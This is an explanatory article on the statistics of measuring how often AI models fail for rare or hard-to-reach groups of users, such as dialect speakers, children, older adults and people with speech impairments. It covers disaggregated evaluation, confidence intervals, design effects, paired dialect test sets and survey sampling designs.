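# Measuring how AI models fail for rare and hard-to-reach groups of users

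## What is being estimated, and why ordinary samples miss it

The failure rate of an AI model is the share of a defined set of uses, by a defined group of people, in which the model's behaviour falls below a stated standard. A speech recogniser might fail when it gets more than one word in ten wrong, and a chatbot when its answer is false or unusable. Evaluators often report a single rate for everyone, but some groups fare much worse than that average. *Gender Shades*, a study by Buolamwini and Gebru of commercial programs that classify faces by gender, found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for other groups. It is among the best-known cases cited in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024). *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026)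 reviews similar findings for the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which often fail on reasoning problems posed in African American Vernacular English that they solve reliably in standardised English.

The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which reports a model's performance separately for each group. It needs enough people from each group, but ordinary samples often contain almost no one from the rare ones.

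In a hypothetical chat service, one language group makes up 1% of users. The model fails members of this group 15% of the time and everyone else 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 15% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.1%, compared with 5.0% without the group. Even if the model failed these users every time, the overall rate would reach only 5.95%, so someone who watches only the average is unlikely to notice the group's failures.

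### An average over people, tasks and answers

Written out, the failure rate of a group is

F = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ pᵢₜ

Here N is the number of people in the group, and wᵢₜ is the share of person i's uses that consist of task t, so each person's shares add up to 1. pᵢₜ is the probability that the model's answer to that person on that task falls below the standard. We use a probability because a language model generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same request well one time and badly the next. Changing the people, the tasks or the treatment of varying answers changes what F measures.

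A group's failure rate can depend on whether the average counts every member equally or every message equally. Suppose half of the language group send one message a week and meet failures 25% of the time, while the other half send nine a week and meet failures 5% of the time. The average over members is 15%, but the average over messages is 7% because the heavy users send nine of every ten messages. Both figures are correct, so an evaluator has to decide which one fits the question. In the running case, every member counts equally.

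The overall failure rate depends just as much on the mix of tasks. If the model fails on 5% of members' everyday questions and 35% of their letters to public offices, its overall failure rate is 15% when members send two questions for every letter and 20% when they send equal numbers, with no change in the model. The US standards agency NIST (2026), in *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the particular questions in a test set, from generalized accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because the test questions are only a sample of that universe.

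For a language group, "similar questions" has to mean questions in the words that its members use. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*, tested models on 1,152 pictures to do with Bengali culture, with the same questions and captions in standard Bangla and in five regional dialects. Scores dropped in the dialects, most of all for captions, and the standard-language score alone overstated what the models could do. (A small language model produced the dialect versions, and native speakers checked only a sample of them, so some of the drop may come from odd phrasing.)

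A model's answer to the same request can vary, so a 15% failure rate can describe two different experiences. If the same 15% of requests always fail, a person who repeats a request five times has a 15% chance of seeing a failure. If every request has a 15% chance of failing on each try, the chance of at least one failure in five tries is 56%. NIST found this kind of difference in a set of real models that scored about 83% on two groups of test questions, one about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next.

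### How a sample stands in for a group

Evaluators can't observe every use, so they draw a sample. They select it from a sampling frame, which is a list or procedure such as a register of accounts or random telephone dialing. A person's chance of entering the sample is their inclusion probability, which is zero for anyone missing from the frame. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known inclusion probability above zero. These probabilities need not be equal, as the statistician Marc Elliott explained at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Improving Health Research on Small Populations* (2018). An evaluator can select a small group at ten times the ordinary rate, as long as each member of that group counts a tenth as much in any figure for the whole population.

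Estimates from samples have two sources of error, variance and bias. Variance is how much the estimates would scatter if the evaluator repeatedly drew new samples. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true value. The expected squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance, and only the variance shrinks as the sample grows.

Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, describes a well-known polling failure. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* mailed presidential election questionnaires to ten million Americans whose names came from telephone directories, lists of car owners and voter registers. Two million people replied, and 57% of them favoured Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. The sampling frame overrepresented well-off people, and so did the replies. About eighty years later, two statisticians reweighted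 the replies using how respondents said they had voted in 1932. This gave the right winner but still greatly underestimated Roosevelt's share of the vote.

### Rare, unlisted, disputed or unwilling

*Defining hard-to-survey populations* (Tourangeau, 2014) classifies the reasons surveys miss certain groups by the step that fails: sampling people, identifying them, finding them, persuading them to take part or interviewing them. Evaluators of AI models face four main difficulties, and a larger sample solves only one of them.

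A rare group is a small share of the population. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) uses the term for shares ranging from a tenth to less than a thousandth. One example from the National Academies workshop is Chinese Americans, who make up about 1% of US residents. Most of them would be willing to answer a survey, but a general sample has to be very large to include many of them.

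Other groups appear on no list, whatever their size. UNFPA's *Hard to Count Populations Brief* gives the example of nomadic peoples, for whom a sampling frame of addresses does not work because they move. Substitute frames can leave out the people being studied. Kalton and Anderson cite a telephone sample, drawn by random dialling, that under-represented deaf people. A voice-based test of an AI assistant would under-represent them too.

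Disputed membership is harder to handle, because it is unclear whose failure rate is being measured. For example, reasonable counts of people who speak Scots, a close relative of English spoken in Scotland, differ widely. In a 2009 survey for the Scottish Government's *Public Attitudes Towards the Scots Language* (2010), 85% of adults said they spoke Scots, even if only occasionally or rarely, while 64% agreed that they did not really think of it as a language. *Named into being?* (Sebba, 2018) reports earlier estimates of the share who speak Scots of 53% and 30%. Before the 2011 census, the company that tested the question on Scots warned that people who spoke in very similar ways would answer differently, and that the question would yield no "meaningful data".

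According to the Scots Language Centre, 1,541,693 people said in the census that they could speak Scots, which is 30% of the population, but only 55,817 (about 1%) wrote it in as a language they used at home. The home-language question had no box to tick for Scots, and Sebba points out that people who had already reported it may not have known whether to do so again. Whether Scots speakers count as a rare group therefore depends on which question is used. Suppose a model fails 15% of the time for people who wrote in Scots and 5% of the time for the others who said they could speak it. Its failure rate for Scots speakers is then 15% by the narrow definition and about 5.4% by the broad one.

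A user's dialect cannot always be identified from what they type. Many Arabic sentences, for example, are valid in several dialects. *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023) shows how this limits accuracy on datasets that give each sentence one dialect label. If 40% of the sentences are valid in two dialects, even an ideal classifier can expect to match only 80% of the labels, because it has to guess on that 40% and guesses wrong half the time. *DialectLLM* (2026), a framework for generating dialogue in varieties of English, notes that short conversations are especially ambiguous. *NADI 2024* (2024), which reports on a dialect-labelling contest, observes that Arabic speakers perceive their own country's dialect differently depending on their background and the communities they have met, so native speakers are not a fixed standard either. A program that picks out users from their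 text will most easily find those whose dialect is most marked, and the model may well treat them differently from other speakers of the dialect.

Finally, some people will not or cannot take part. Sunghee Lee, a survey researcher at the National Academies workshop, gave the example of people who inject drugs and may not want to admit it to an interviewer. Someone with severely impaired speech may be willing but unable to complete a telephone interview. Leaving such people out biases the estimate whenever they differ from those who take part. In the running case, suppose 60% of the language group would agree to a test, and the model fails 10% of the time for them and 22.5% of the time for the 40% who would refuse. The true failure rate for the group is 15%, but a sample of volunteers will give an estimate of about 10%. Adding more volunteers will make that estimate look more certain without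 correcting it.

These difficulties occur together in real groups. *Conducting Respondent-Driven Sampling with Ethnic Minority Populations* (Leonard, 2025) describes minorities that are rare, have no sampling frame, and are excluded by surveys in the majority language.

### Twenty people out of two thousand

Rarity alone is enough to spoil the estimate, even if the evaluator in the running case has a perfect sampling frame, undisputed group membership and full cooperation. A random sample of 2,000 users will include about 20 members of the language group, but chance can easily make it 12 or 29. If it includes 20, each does one task, and the model fails three of those tasks, the direct estimate, which uses only the group's own results, is 15%. That happens to be exactly the true rate.

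The evaluator cannot know the true failure rate from a sample, so they need a confidence interval, which is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The textbook formula is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of observations. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. For three failures in 20, the interval runs from −0.6% to 31%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. For no failures in 20, the interval has zero width, although 20 observations cannot prove that the model never fails.

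Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both absurdities in results from a real test of 20 questions. They also simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. At 100 observations, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data, also did poorly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval.

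The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Unlike the textbook interval, it calculates the spread from each candidate rate rather than from the observed share, which is unreliable in a small sample. For three failures in 20, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so the group's failure rate may be no higher than other users' or seven times as high.

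Finding no failures among 20 people is hardly more reassuring. If the true failure rate were 14%, about one in twenty samples of that size would contain no failures, and Wilson's upper limit for none in 20 is 16%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a program for analysing AI evaluations that reports no statistics below 15 observations, a minimum that a sample of 20 only just exceeds. The paper also cites a count of more than 400 published papers on AI test sets, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

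The number of people needed depends on the margin of error. A margin of 5 percentage points either side of 15% requires 1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.05², or about 196 members of the group. If the group makes up 1% of users, finding that many means screening about 19,600 people. At half a minute each, the screening takes 163 hours, before any tasks are tested. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement to 784 members and 78,400 people screened.

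Surveys on this scale exist. Kalton and Anderson describe one of disabled people in Britain that began with postal questionnaires to 250,000 households, of which 85.6% replied. The method depends on a very cheap first question, and such questions misclassify some people. Suppose the evaluator's question identifies all 196 members among the 19,600 but also lets in 1% of everyone else, or 194 people. About half of the identified group would then be non-members, and its measured failure rate would fall from 15% to 10%.

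A second, more careful check can remove the outsiders, but Kalton and Anderson quote a rule that two stages are worthwhile only if the careful check costs at least six times as much as the quick one. Later checks also cannot recover members whom the quick question missed. When nearly everyone screened is an outsider, the members wrongly turned away can be a tiny fraction of all the people turned away and still make up a large part of a rare group.

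### A thousand prompts from five speakers

Giving each member more tasks can make up for finding fewer members, but only up to a point. Results from one person resemble one another because the person's accent, spelling and favourite subjects stay the same, so the tenth result from one person adds less information than the first result from someone new.

The design effect puts a number on the loss. It is the variance of an estimate under the design used, divided by its variance under simple random sampling of the same size. Survey statisticians worked out a formula for samples of neighbourhoods, where the people next door tend to be alike, and Kalton and Anderson give it in the version of the statistician Leslie Kish. Carried over to people who each do m tasks, it reads

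design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between two results from the same person. At r = 0 every result is independent. At r = 1 one result per person already tells everything. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

Suppose 40 members of the language group do 10 tasks each, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 400 results give about as much precision as 211 independent ones. This exceeds the target of 196 and requires screening only 4,000 people. If r is 0.3, the design effect rises to 3.7, the effective sample size drops to 108, and the margin of error widens to nearly 7 points.

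If five speakers each write 200 prompts, the evaluator has 1,000 results and, by the textbook formula, a margin of about 2 points. But with r at 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, which reduces the effective sample size to 48 and widens the margin to 10 points. With r at 0.3, the effective sample size is only 16. More prompts from the same five speakers would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of speakers divided by r, which is 50 when r is 0.1 and about 17 when r is 0.3.

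Even these figures are generous. The formula treats the five as a random draw from the group, and five colleagues or five students at one university are nothing of the kind. The value of r is also a guess when only five people stand behind it. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a closely related problem, test questions that come in batches about the same passage of text. In small samples, intervals from the textbook formula failed even after the standard correction for batches, and only a Bayesian model with the batches built in had the right coverage. What a thousand prompts from five speakers can measure precisely is how the model serves those five speakers. (A similar loss affects samples in which participants recruit their friends, since friends resemble each other too.)

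### Dropped, or merged into "other"

Many analysts would rather not report an estimate with an interval from 5% to 36%. Herlihy and colleagues use hospital records of diabetes patients to show how quickly subgroups become small enough to produce intervals this wide. Their evaluation data had 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 were women. Of those women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of the 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. They write that, in practice, analysts tend to leave out groups that are too small or merge them into a category such as "other".

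Leaving the group out of the running case changes the overall failure rate only from 5.1% to 5.0%, so the omission is hard to notice. Merging the group with other small groups also hides its failure rate. Say the service has four other small language groups, each also 1% of users, and the model fails them at the ordinary 5%. The 2,000 users then include about 100 "others" with a failure rate of 7%. The Wilson interval for seven failures among 100 users is about 3% to 14%. This is much narrower than the interval for the language group's 20 users alone, but it excludes that group's true rate of 15%.

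Merging is defensible when the sample is this small. As an estimate for the language group, the merged figure is typically wrong by about 8 points, nearly all of it bias. The direct estimate from 20 people is typically wrong by about the same amount, all of it variance. With ten times as many users, the direct estimate's typical error falls to 2.5 points, while the merged figure stays 8 points off. The regression that Herlihy and colleagues propose is a compromise that borrows information from related groups but still gives each group its own estimate.

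Merging groups also lets differences between them cancel out. If the model failed one of the other four groups at 1% instead of 5%, the figure for "others" would improve to 6.2%, even though the model would still fail the worst-served group just as often. Once the groups are merged in the published results, nobody else can separate them. A published count of 3 failures among 20 members is weak evidence, but others can add to it. Two more samples with the same result would bring the total to 9 failures among 60 members and the interval to about 8% to 26%, which is entirely above the 5% failure rate for other users.

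## Test sets written or recorded by members of the group

An evaluator who can't find 196 members of a group among a service's users may still be able to hire a dozen of them to write the test. They could, for example, rewrite an existing test in their own dialect. The tasks and correct answers stay the same, so any change in the model's score has to come from the wording.

Members can also write new questions in their own language. The wording is then more natural and the writers choose what to ask, but no question has an exact equivalent in another language, so a lower score may only mean that the questions were harder. Members who make recordings can all read out the same sentences, which keeps the words constant while the voices vary. If they talk freely instead, the words vary too, and someone has to transcribe every recording before counting errors.

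Having a model write the questions is cheaper, but it may not write them in the dialect. In the 2026 paper *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, a native speaker of Bavarian, a dialect of southern Germany, checked 100 items that GPT-4o-mini was supposed to write in Bavarian. In 70 of them, the question was in Standard German.

### The same question in two dialects

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built ReDial, a set of 1,216 paired prompts, for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. Each pair has a standard English version and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which about 80% of African Americans speak. The standard English versions come from seven public tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. In a typical planning problem, the model reads the steps of a project and must work out how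 quickly someone could finish it if some steps can overlap.

Thirteen self-described proficient AAVE speakers rewrote the prompts. Nobody tested their proficiency, because the dialect has no agreed boundary. Those who rewrote the programming tasks had a background in computer science. The writers were told to make each prompt sound natural without changing numbers, units, names or equations. The editing page blocked copying and pasting, which made it harder to use an AI model for the work.

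A second AAVE speaker then checked whether each rewrite sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o then judged three times whether each rewrite was a valid paraphrase, and a person reviewed any that it rejected all three times. The writers revised faulty prompts until all of them passed.

The tests date from late 2024. Every model did worse in AAVE, and the drop was statistically significant for all but one small model, Llama-3-8B. With plain prompting, the average share of correct answers fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. GPT-4o's planning score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, though telling it to reason step by step raised the AAVE score to 66.2%.

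Some of these failures had little to do with reasoning. For example, GPT-4o misread one AAVE instruction to name a function `python_function` as a general remark and gave the function another name. Unfamiliar text also does not fully explain the failures. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard prompts until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAVE ones, and the larger models still did better on the misspelled prompts than on AAVE.

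Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the evaluator in the running case has 400 questions in the service's main language, and members of the language group rewrite each one. The model fails 20 of the originals (5%) and 60 of the rewrites (15%). It fails 16 questions in both versions, which gives no evidence about the effect of wording. It fails another 44 only in the group's language and 4 only in the main language. If wording made no difference, these 48 would split roughly evenly. McNemar's test, which Lin and colleagues used, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance.

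The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.3 points with the paired design. With unrelated questions in the two languages, the margin would be 4.1 points, and reducing it to 3.3 would take about 640 questions in each language.

### Newer models on the same pairs

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, removed duplicates from ReDial, tidied the prompts and ran them on newer models. Every model still had a lower overall score in AAVE than in Standardized English, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives failure rates on the two versions. The 2024 models received plain prompts, and the 2026 results are for models that reasoned before answering, as o1 does by default.

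| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.8% | 28.4% | 11.6 | Lin and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 19.0% | 5.5 | Lin and colleagues |
| o1 | 10.8% | 13.4% | 2.6 | Lin and colleagues |
| Qwen 27B | 7.7% | 12.1% | 4.4 | Yang |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 3.1 | Yang |

GPT-5.5's gap is far smaller than GPT-4o's but no smaller than o1's. The gap looks larger relative to the remaining failures, because GPT-5.5 fails about a third more often in AAVE than in standard English. Comparisons between the two years are rough because Yang made the planning problems harder by demanding answers in seconds, and weighted the four kinds of task equally, whereas Lin and colleagues weighted them by number of prompts.

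Other recent papers report similar results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reverses the design of ReDial. It uses real tweets by people whom an earlier project had classed as probable speakers of the dialect, and standard English versions written by a model. All six open-weight models tested favoured standard English, even when the user was writing in the dialect. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that AI agents that handle email score lower when the requests are in dialect, although a program made those requests by inserting as many dialect features as it could. For speech, *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) cites a 2025 test on dialects of south-east Germany in which even the best model transcribed dialect much less accurately than Standard German.

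### The gap between communities as a result in its own right

ReDial compares two ways of writing, but a service with users in dozens of languages needs to compare them all and usually has no matched prompts for doing so. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) proposes that evaluators of content moderation publish the gap between the best-served and worst-served language communities as a headline result. Native speakers would write or validate the test cases, and each harmful message would have a harmless counterpart that looks as similar as possible.

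Sabadin and colleagues propose counting the cases where a moderation system misses harm aimed at speakers of a language separately from those where it wrongly flags their harmless speech. They tried this on five openly available systems, using existing test sets in eleven languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the cases, which cover the same kinds of hateful and harmless messages in each language but are not translations of one another.

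Both counts matter because if only wrongly flagged messages were counted, Hindi speakers would seem to be treated most fairly. The Hindi test set is in the Latin alphabet, as is a lot of informal Hindi online. Qwen3Guard 8B, a model built to screen messages for harm, wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi messages, the lowest share of any language. But it also missed 77% of the Hindi messages that were hateful without using a slur or an insult, the highest share of any language, compared with 9% in English.

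Another system, PolyGuard, failed Arabic speakers in both ways. It flagged 69% of harmless Arabic messages, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of hateful ones, compared with less than 6% in every other language except Hindi. Native speakers could usually tell the same hateful and harmless Arabic messages apart, and their accuracy on the two types averaged 86%.

Sabadin and colleagues sort moderation failures into seven types:

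- treating a dialect's grammar or vocabulary as a sign of harm
- mistaking language used within a group, such as a reclaimed slur, for an attack on it
- treating the name of a group as evidence of abuse
- building the prejudices of the people who labelled the data into the system
- working badly in languages with little training data
- missing harm in mixed languages or scripts
- missing harm that contains no harmful words, such as a stranger asking a child to keep a secret

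The sixth type covers both code-switched text, which moves between languages, and transliterated text, which puts one language in another's script. The proposal does not break it down further, but the Hindi results show two ways that detection fails. A list of offensive words in the usual Hindi script matched nothing in the Latin alphabet, so it flagged no harmless messages and missed every hateful one. Qwen3Guard can process Latin letters but still detected little of the hate. A third system, a toxicity classifier, missed only 19% of the hateful messages, so the script alone does not make the task impossible. Nobody has measured the error rates for most kinds of harm in mixed language.

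When languages are ranked by failure rate, one will come out worst even if the model works equally well in all of them. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and each is tested with 100 cases. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. With 400 cases per language, the average gap would still be 4.6 points. They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance produces, and publishing that figure beside the observed gap.

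With about 200 cases per language, there is a four-in-five chance of detecting one language whose failure rate is 10 percentage points higher than the rest. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per language. These numbers assume that the cases are independent, but many of the hateful cases were variations on about 20 templates per language, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large.

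All three authors run or advise a company that sells moderation software, so they have a stake in how others measure such software. But they tested none of their own products, and they released their data. Members of a group can also disagree about what counts as a failure, which is a harder problem. French annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French messages as hateful, so native speakers would often have agreed with a system that flagged them.

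### Voices that few collections contain

Many groups speak to a model rather than type, and models have trouble recognizing the speech of some of them. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents WildASR, a speech recognition test made from existing recordings of real people. It covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but it includes children and older adults only in English and Chinese because good recordings of those groups are scarce in Japanese and Korean. Even in English, two of the three sets for particular groups of speakers have only 300 recordings.

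Tay and colleagues tested seven systems. For English-speaking children, the best system, Gemini 3 Pro, got 18.2% of words wrong and the worst got 29.4%. For older English speakers, no system got more than 2.9% wrong. In Chinese, character error rates ranged from 23.4% to 65.1% for children and from 18.6% to 52.6% for older adults. People who transcribed a sample of WildASR had an error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech was intelligible.

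These results don't show that age matters more in Chinese, because the "older" English speakers were anyone aged 50 or over, whereas the Chinese recordings came from a collection of conversations with very old people. Tay and colleagues also chose older speakers whose voices showed the effects of age but who had little trace of a regional dialect. This isolates the effect of an ageing voice but leaves out older people who speak a dialect, whom the systems may serve worst.

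The usual error measure, word error rate, counts every wrong word equally. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) gives the example of dropping the "a" from "a snack for" and turning "plastic snake" into "plastic snack". Both errors get the same score, though only the second changes the meaning. The paper analysed about 185,000 recordings with four older open models. Speaker traits, recording conditions, dataset and model together explained 4% of the variation in word error rate, but 29% in a measure that gives less weight to errors that preserve the meaning. An evaluator who defines failure as one wrong word in ten may therefore overlook some of the burden on people with unusual speech.

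### Sentences the model has already practised

The Speech Accessibility Project collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke and ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Its second challenge invited teams to build speech recognisers for these speakers. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry built by further training a public model on about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people. On the official hidden test, the entry got 7.8% of characters wrong, compared with 15.3% for the organisers' system.

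Many participants read the same sentences, so Nguyen and colleagues could separate the effect of a familiar voice from that of a familiar sentence. They trained a model for this purpose and tested it on 124 people whose voices were not in its training data. It got 2.58% of characters wrong on sentences that other people had read in the training data, and 6.42% on new sentences. When speakers from the training data read new sentences, the error rate was 5.02%, so including a sentence in training reduced errors more than including the speaker.

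Before the extra training, the public model did worse on the familiar sentences (16.18%) than on the new ones (9.89%), so the familiar ones were not simply easier. They did tend to be shorter, and among recordings of matching length, the difference after training shrank to 4.89% for familiar sentences against 8.32% for new ones. The sentences also differed in other ways, so Nguyen and colleagues call the result an association rather than proof of cause. Nearly four-fifths of the recordings from these 124 people were of familiar sentences, so an average over all the recordings would have mostly measured how well the model handled sentences it had been trained on.

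The same thing can happen to any test set that evaluators reuse. If the prompts end up in training data, the failure rate on the test can fall while the model gets no better at handling group members' own requests. Suppose the model in the running case fails 15% of the rewritten prompts, and its developer then trains on them. If failures fall in the same proportion as the errors on familiar sentences, the failure rate on the test will drop to 6%, barely above everyone else's 5%. The failure rate on members' new requests could still be 15%.

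Leaks can also distort a paired test in the other direction, by exaggerating the effect of dialect. Four of the seven tests behind ReDial had been public since 2021, years before anyone wrote the AAVE versions, so a model may have been trained on the original half of a pair but not the AAVE half. Lin and colleagues gave every programming function the same new name to make memorised answers less useful, but they could not rule the problem out. Evaluators can keep some prompts private, as *Alexandria* (2026), a translation test for 13 Arabic dialects, does.

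### Other tasks and other members

Even with no leaks, a paired test measures only how a change in wording affects results on a fixed list of tasks. The group's failure rate also depends on what members ask for and how they ask for it. If the language group's extra failures all come in letters to public offices, a paired test of everyday questions will show no gap. ReDial's logic puzzles and programming exercises are convenient because they have definite answers, but they were not chosen to reflect what AAVE speakers often ask for help with.

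A paired test can also overstate the failure rate. Many people switch to the standard language when they expect a machine to misunderstand them. Suppose members of the language group do so in half of their messages, and the model fails 5% of those messages and 25% of the ones in their own language. The group's failure rate is 15%, but a test entirely in its own language will report 25%. (The lower figure leaves out the effort of switching, which is a cost of its own.)

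ReDial tests only how well a model reads the dialect, since the answers are numbers, code or fixed labels. Writing the dialect may be harder for models. In *Alexandria*, models consistently translated better from Arabic dialects into English than from English into the dialects, and did worst with the dialects of north-west Africa. A model could therefore understand a user's request for a letter in their own dialect but write the letter badly.

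Rewriting also changes more than grammar. Some of ReDial's AAVE prompts are chattier than the originals, explain the examples at greater length or contain typos. The gap therefore measures the combined effect of dialect, informality and whatever else the writers changed. This may suit an evaluator who wants to know how well a model handles the way people type, but it makes it harder to find out which feature of the dialect causes the failures.

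The other weakness is who does the writing. Eleven of ReDial's thirteen writers gave personal details. All eleven were between 23 and 35 years old and had a university degree, and nine were men. None of the three people who validated the rewrites in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* was from the South. Writers also need a good command of the standard variety to understand the original text. For a small language, this excludes members who speak only that language, and they depend most on the model handling it well.

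Thirteen people wrote 1,216 prompts, or about 94 each. McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, but a writer's unusual style could widen or narrow the gap in all of that writer's pairs. Pairing controls for the difficulty of each task but not for this similarity. If the correlation between one writer's pairs were 0.1, the design effect would be about 10. The 1,216 pairs would then carry as much information as about 119 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about three times as wide as the usual formula gives. Nobody has published the true correlation. Model after model does worse on the AAVE prompts, but this consistency doesn't help much because all of the models were tested on the work of the same thirteen people.

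An evaluator can at least record who wrote each prompt, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling writers instead of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues resampled speakers instead of recordings. Their 508 recordings of people who had had a stroke came from only four speakers, and the interval for the error rate ran from 3% to 17%. The error rate varied even more with severity. On new sentences, it was 1.9% for the 37 speakers whose speech a standard recogniser transcribed most accurately, and 30.6% for the 26 whose speech it transcribed least accurately.

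Reweighting can correct for some differences between the people tested and the rest of the group. Nguyen and colleagues tested models on a panel of 41 speakers. Their best model trained without those speakers got 6.09% of characters wrong on the panel and 7.87% on the official hidden test. Giving each medical condition the weight it had among the hidden speakers raised the panel's error rate to 6.79%, which closed about two-fifths of the gap. The rest may have come from differences within each condition, since a small panel has few of the speakers who are hardest to transcribe. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to relying on such categories in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*. They argue that people's voices change with age, illness and who they are talking to, and that a group can be well represented in a set of recordings and still be served badly by the resulting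 system.

### A cheap alarm

These objections are good reasons not to publish the result of a paired test as the group's failure rate, but weaker reasons not to run the test. If each of 400 prompts takes ten minutes to rewrite and five to check, the whole set takes 100 hours, compared with 163 hours just to screen for 196 members of the group. The paired set can also be reused, so testing the next version of the model takes little work beyond running it on the same prompts.

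A gap that recurs across versions shows that the model handles some members' wording worse, even if nobody knows how many members write that way or how often they make such requests. That is enough reason to ask the developer for an explanation or pay for a larger study. A test that finds no gap is much less informative, because the model may fail on tasks the writers never included.

A test set written or recorded by members of the group is only useful as a warning while its prompts are new to the model. An evaluator could publish half of the prompts and keep the other half private. If the gap in performance between the group and other users then narrows on the published half and stays the same on the private half, the model has probably trained on the published prompts.

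## Participants drawn from lists, places and online panels

To estimate how often a model fails for a group, rather than just find signs of failure with a test set, an evaluator needs group members who bring their own requests, and needs to know each member's probability of being included in the sample. Several survey designs provide these inclusion probabilities, and all of them start from a sampling frame. Most AI studies that recruit people instead use cheaper panels of people who have signed up for paid studies, and the inclusion probabilities of panel members are unknown.

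### Getting more out of each screening interview

Finding 196 members of the language group by screening a random sample takes about 19,600 short interviews, so evaluators look for the cheapest way to ask, and that choice affects who answers. In the United States in the 1980s, about 7% of households had no telephone, but Kalton and Anderson note that telephone surveys under-represented poor households, Southern households and households headed by young or non-white people. British postal screening had reply rates of 80% to 87%, but the people who did not reply could have included a large part of a rare group. If a chat service screened its users with a pop-up question in its main language, it would tend to miss the members who read that language least well.

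The screening question must also miss very few members of the group. Kalton and Anderson cite a rule that false negatives should stay below a quarter of the group's share of the population. For a 1% group, fewer than one in every 400 people turned away should be a member, and even at that limit the question would miss about a quarter of the group. Evaluators can reduce these misses by making the first question broader than the real definition. A study of children's hearing used a lower threshold for deafness in its home test than in the laboratory test that followed. An evaluator could ask whether anyone in the family speaks the language, and check later whether the person does.

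Multiplicity sampling asks people about their relatives as well as themselves, so each interview covers more people. If respondents report on their siblings, a member with two siblings in separate homes has three chances of being found, so they count a third as much as a member with none. The design can reach people in care homes, whom household surveys miss. But the evaluator still has to contact the relatives, and some people would not want a brother or sister to disclose that they belong to a stigmatised group. In an American pilot survey that asked about neighbours instead, the answers were good enough to contact only 70% of the neighbours.

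### Oversampling one region

Screening the same number of people also finds more members where the group is concentrated. Suppose one region has 10% of the service's users but half of the language group. Members then make up 5% of users in the region and about 0.56% elsewhere. If handling a member costs no more than handling a non-member, the most efficient plan samples the region at three times the rate used elsewhere (√(5/0.56) ≈ 3).

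With this plan, 19,600 interviews yield about 327 members instead of 196. The group is evenly split between the region and elsewhere, but 245 of these members come from the region and 82 from elsewhere. If the model fails members in the region 20% of the time and other members 10% of the time, the raw failure rate in the sample is 17.5% instead of the true 15%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving each person a weight of one divided by their inclusion probability, so a member from outside the region counts three times as much as one from inside it.

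The correction costs precision, because half of the estimate now rests on 82 people. Kish's approximation gives the cost as

design effect ≈ n × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

where n is the number of people and wᵢ is person i's weight. With 245 weights of 1 and 82 weights of 3, the design effect is 327 × 983 / 491², or about 1.33, and the effective sample size is 245. Oversampling has therefore improved on the original 196 by a quarter, although the number of members rose by two-thirds.

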